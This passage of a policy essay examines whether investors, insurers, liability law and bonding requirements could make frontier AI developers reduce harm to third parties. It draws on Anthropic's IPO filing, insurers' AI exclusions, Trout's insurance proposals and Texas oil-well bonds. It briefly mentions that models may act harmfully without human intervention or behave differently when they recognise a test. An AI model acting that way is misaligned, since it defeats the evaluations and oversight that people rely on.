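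Anthropic will probably need more money. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the listing at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Unless customers pay the whole difference, investors will have another chance to set conditions, and they can refuse to buy new shares even if existing shares carry no votes.

Going public made Anthropic describe its dangers in more detail. American law requires a company going public to tell buyers of its shares what might cost them money, and Anthropic used about 94 pages to do so. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports warnings in the filing that AI could pose existential risks, that models might take harmful actions without human intervention, and that Anthropic may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended. A self-funded division of a large company does not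 have to publish its own prospectus.

However, these disclosures are for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing presents harms as possible costs to Anthropic and doesn't describe how the company's products could harm other people. The filing mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions their loss of skills. Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" that would report harm to outsiders, including who had checked the AI's work and whether they had the authority to overrule it. A legislature could require one from any developer, including one that never sells shares.

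### Safety practices at self-funded and outside-funded labs

Investors might have made labs safer through private demands. If so, labs that depend on investors should have better safety practices than labs that don't. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, asks a panel of experts to grade the leading companies. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D.

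Three of these five labs relied on outside investors at the time, while Alphabet and Meta still funded most of their AI spending with their own cash. On the usual American scale (C+ = 2.3, C = 2.0, D = 1.0), the outside-funded labs averaged about 1.9 and the other two 1.5. But this gap is much smaller than the differences within each group, and without Anthropic the outside-funded average drops to about 1.65.

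Five companies are too few to infer a cause from. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, so their beliefs could explain both the company's policies and its appeal to certain investors. xAI depended on investors as much as Anthropic did and still received a D. The index also grades what companies publish and promise, and a lab that needs to impress customers, recruits and regulators may publish more without being much safer. These grades give premise 4 little support but do not refute it.

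### Insurers retreat from AI

An insurer has a more direct interest in third-party harm than a lender does. If a company with liability insurance injures someone, the insurer pays the claim, up to the policy's limit.

Since late 2025, many insurers have tried to avoid covering losses from AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any claim resulting from any use of AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers made similar requests for general liability policies, and that state regulators approved more than 80% of these requests. Some exclusions took effect in January 2026.

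Insurers have also begun to exclude AI-related claims from policies that protect directors and executives. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes most of these exclusions as almost absolute but not yet standard, so a company can often find a policy without one.

An insurer can give a company a reason to test its AI by making cover conditional on testing. If the insurer instead excludes all AI claims, the company may carry on without cover or use less AI, which would reduce developers' income. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their adoption of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions.

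Much of the risk remains in older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call silent coverage. Insurers may have to pay AI claims under these policies without having charged for the risk. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing AI agents.

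Insurers also fear that many customers will make claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim each year, and every claim is the same size. If accidents are independent, it will pay about 10 claims in a typical year and hardly ever more than 20. If every customer uses the same AI model and any fault affects them all, it will pay no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 in the other. The average is still 10 a year, but the insurer could go bankrupt. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could affect many customers.

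AI developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while the lawsuits against it might cost billions. Insurance Journal (2025) added that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money or creating a captive, an insurer owned by the business it insures. Anthropic was reportedly using some of its own funds to help pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

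A developer that pays claims from its own funds is self-funding its liability, so no outside insurer examines its safeguards or charges it more if they are weak. But this doesn't necessarily make the developer careless. A company that pays for its own accidents has a reason to prevent them, up to the value of its assets, whereas an insured company can pass the cost to its insurer.

### When insurance makes a firm more careful

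In a 2025 article on regulation by insurance, Trout compares two effects of insuring a firm. Insurance weakens the firm's reason to take care, which economists call moral hazard. The insurer can counter this by inspecting the firm, charging less if it is safe, making it pay part of each loss or refusing coverage. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the article.

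The firm in the earlier example has assets of 1,000 and a 1% chance of doing 5,000 of harm, for which it would be strictly liable. A precaution would cut that chance to 0.4%.

| | Gain to the firm from taking the precaution |
|---|---|
| No insurance | 6 |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can check the precaution | 30 |
| Full insurance, and the insurer cannot check it | 0 |

Without insurance, the firm can lose only its assets of 1,000, so the precaution saves it 0.6% of that, or 6. With full insurance at a fair price, the premium would be 50 without the precaution and 20 with it. If the precaution costs 8, the firm will take it only when an insurer can check that it has. If it costs 5, the firm will take it when uninsured but not when its insurer can't check, and in that case insurance makes the public less safe.

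The firm would not choose to buy full insurance, even from a good insurer, because it would pay 28 for the premium and the precaution together to avoid an expected loss of only 10. This is one reason Trout thinks frontier AI needs a legal requirement to insure.

Trout argues that insurance can help most where other pressures on a firm are weakest. Customers punish a company whose product injures them, but they have less reason to react when the victims are strangers. Firms also neglect catastrophes that would exceed their assets, that they expect a government to pay for, or that their managers are too optimistic to imagine. Frontier AI has most of these problems. Its developers are racing for market share, and rivals could use any safety research that one of them paid for.

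Whether insurers would reduce the danger depends on how well they can measure it. Fire insurers could measure theirs because buildings burn often enough to show which precautions work, and an inspector can see whether a building has sprinklers. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. States and cities still write the association's model codes into law, partly because insurers base their prices on them.

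Frontier AI is much harder to measure. Econofact notes that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents. Even good records would go out of date quickly, since Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. They suggest that insurers base prices on tests of a model's current behaviour. That could work for ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, but it is less convincing for a catastrophe that has never happened, particularly if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

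Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance for catastrophic harm but not for routine claims, preferably from one specialised insurer that could study each of the few leading developers closely. The insurer might be a mutual, owned by its customers, so each lab would pay part of the cost of another's accident and have a reason to watch its rivals. Owners of American nuclear reactors have shared accident costs in a similar way since Congress revised the Price-Anderson Act.

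AI labs that formed a mutual insurer might refuse to show one another their safety problems, because they compete fiercely. They could also agree on lax standards that suited all of them. Some harm would be too large for any pool they could afford. Anthropic warned in its filing, Nolan reports, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### Making financiers pay for harm

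Governments could give financiers a larger stake in third-party harm by changing who pays for it. Stricter liability is the simplest change, but shareholders and lenders still could not lose more than they put in.

To reduce this problem, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts charge extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse (*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Suppose a certain kind of failure causes 10 units of harm 99 times out of 100 and 50,000 units the other time, for an average of about 510. A firm with assets of 1,000 units can't pay 50,000, but it can pay 510 each time the failure occurs. It would then bear the full expected cost before any catastrophe happened. However, a court would have to estimate how likely the worse outcome had been, and some catastrophes may happen without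 a smaller accident first.

Trout and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds for the most extreme risks. Investors who buy one receive extra interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. The buyer of a bond covering the risk that a Meta model helps a terrorist would have to estimate how likely that is, which Meta's ordinary bondholders have no reason to do. The bond's price would also give the public a rough measure of the danger. The bond would make the developer safer only if the developer's own costs rose with that price.

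A government can also require money in advance, as Texas did with its oil producers. Producers are supposed to plug used-up wells so that oil and salt water do not leak into the groundwater. Small companies could instead take the oil, declare bankruptcy and leave the well to the state. In the early 2000s Texas began to require almost every producer to post a bond, either in cash or through a bonding company that promised to pay. The bond was $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more.

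Judson Boomhower studied the results in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). An earlier version of the paper estimated that about 6% of producers left the industry immediately, mostly small ones with poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average. Small firms' environmental records also improved. Most large firms did not change their output or safety practices, as Shavell's theory predicts, because they already had enough assets to lose.

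The bonds were modest, at most $250,000 for a company with hundreds of wells. They still mattered, because a bonding company that expects to pay will charge more or refuse, and a producer cannot operate without a bond. This is much closer to the discipline in premise 4 than anything AI's lenders have done, because a private financier examined companies for their danger to outsiders, and the law did not let them avoid this by funding their own drilling.

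Bonds would be harder to apply to AI than to oil wells. Texas knew roughly what it cost to plug a well and could send somebody to check, but nobody knows how large a bond would cover the harm from a frontier model. A $10 billion bond would equal less than 6% of Alphabet's yearly operating cash flow, so it might change Alphabet's behaviour as little as the Texas rule changed that of large oil producers. It could drive out small developers, which would improve safety only if they were the dangerous ones. A very large bond might affect even the largest companies, though, because they lack the assets to pay for the worst outcomes.

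Liability, compulsory insurance and bonds can all bind a self-funded company, because they apply to what the company does, however it is funded. A safety clause in a loan has no effect on a company that does not borrow. But a badly written insurance rule could let rich companies avoid it. Several American states allow owners of large vehicle fleets to prove that they can pay claims themselves instead of buying insurance. A similar exemption for AI would leave Alphabet and Microsoft without an outside insurer. So would letting them use a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it covers. Trout's proposal would not accept coverage from a captive that insures only its owner.
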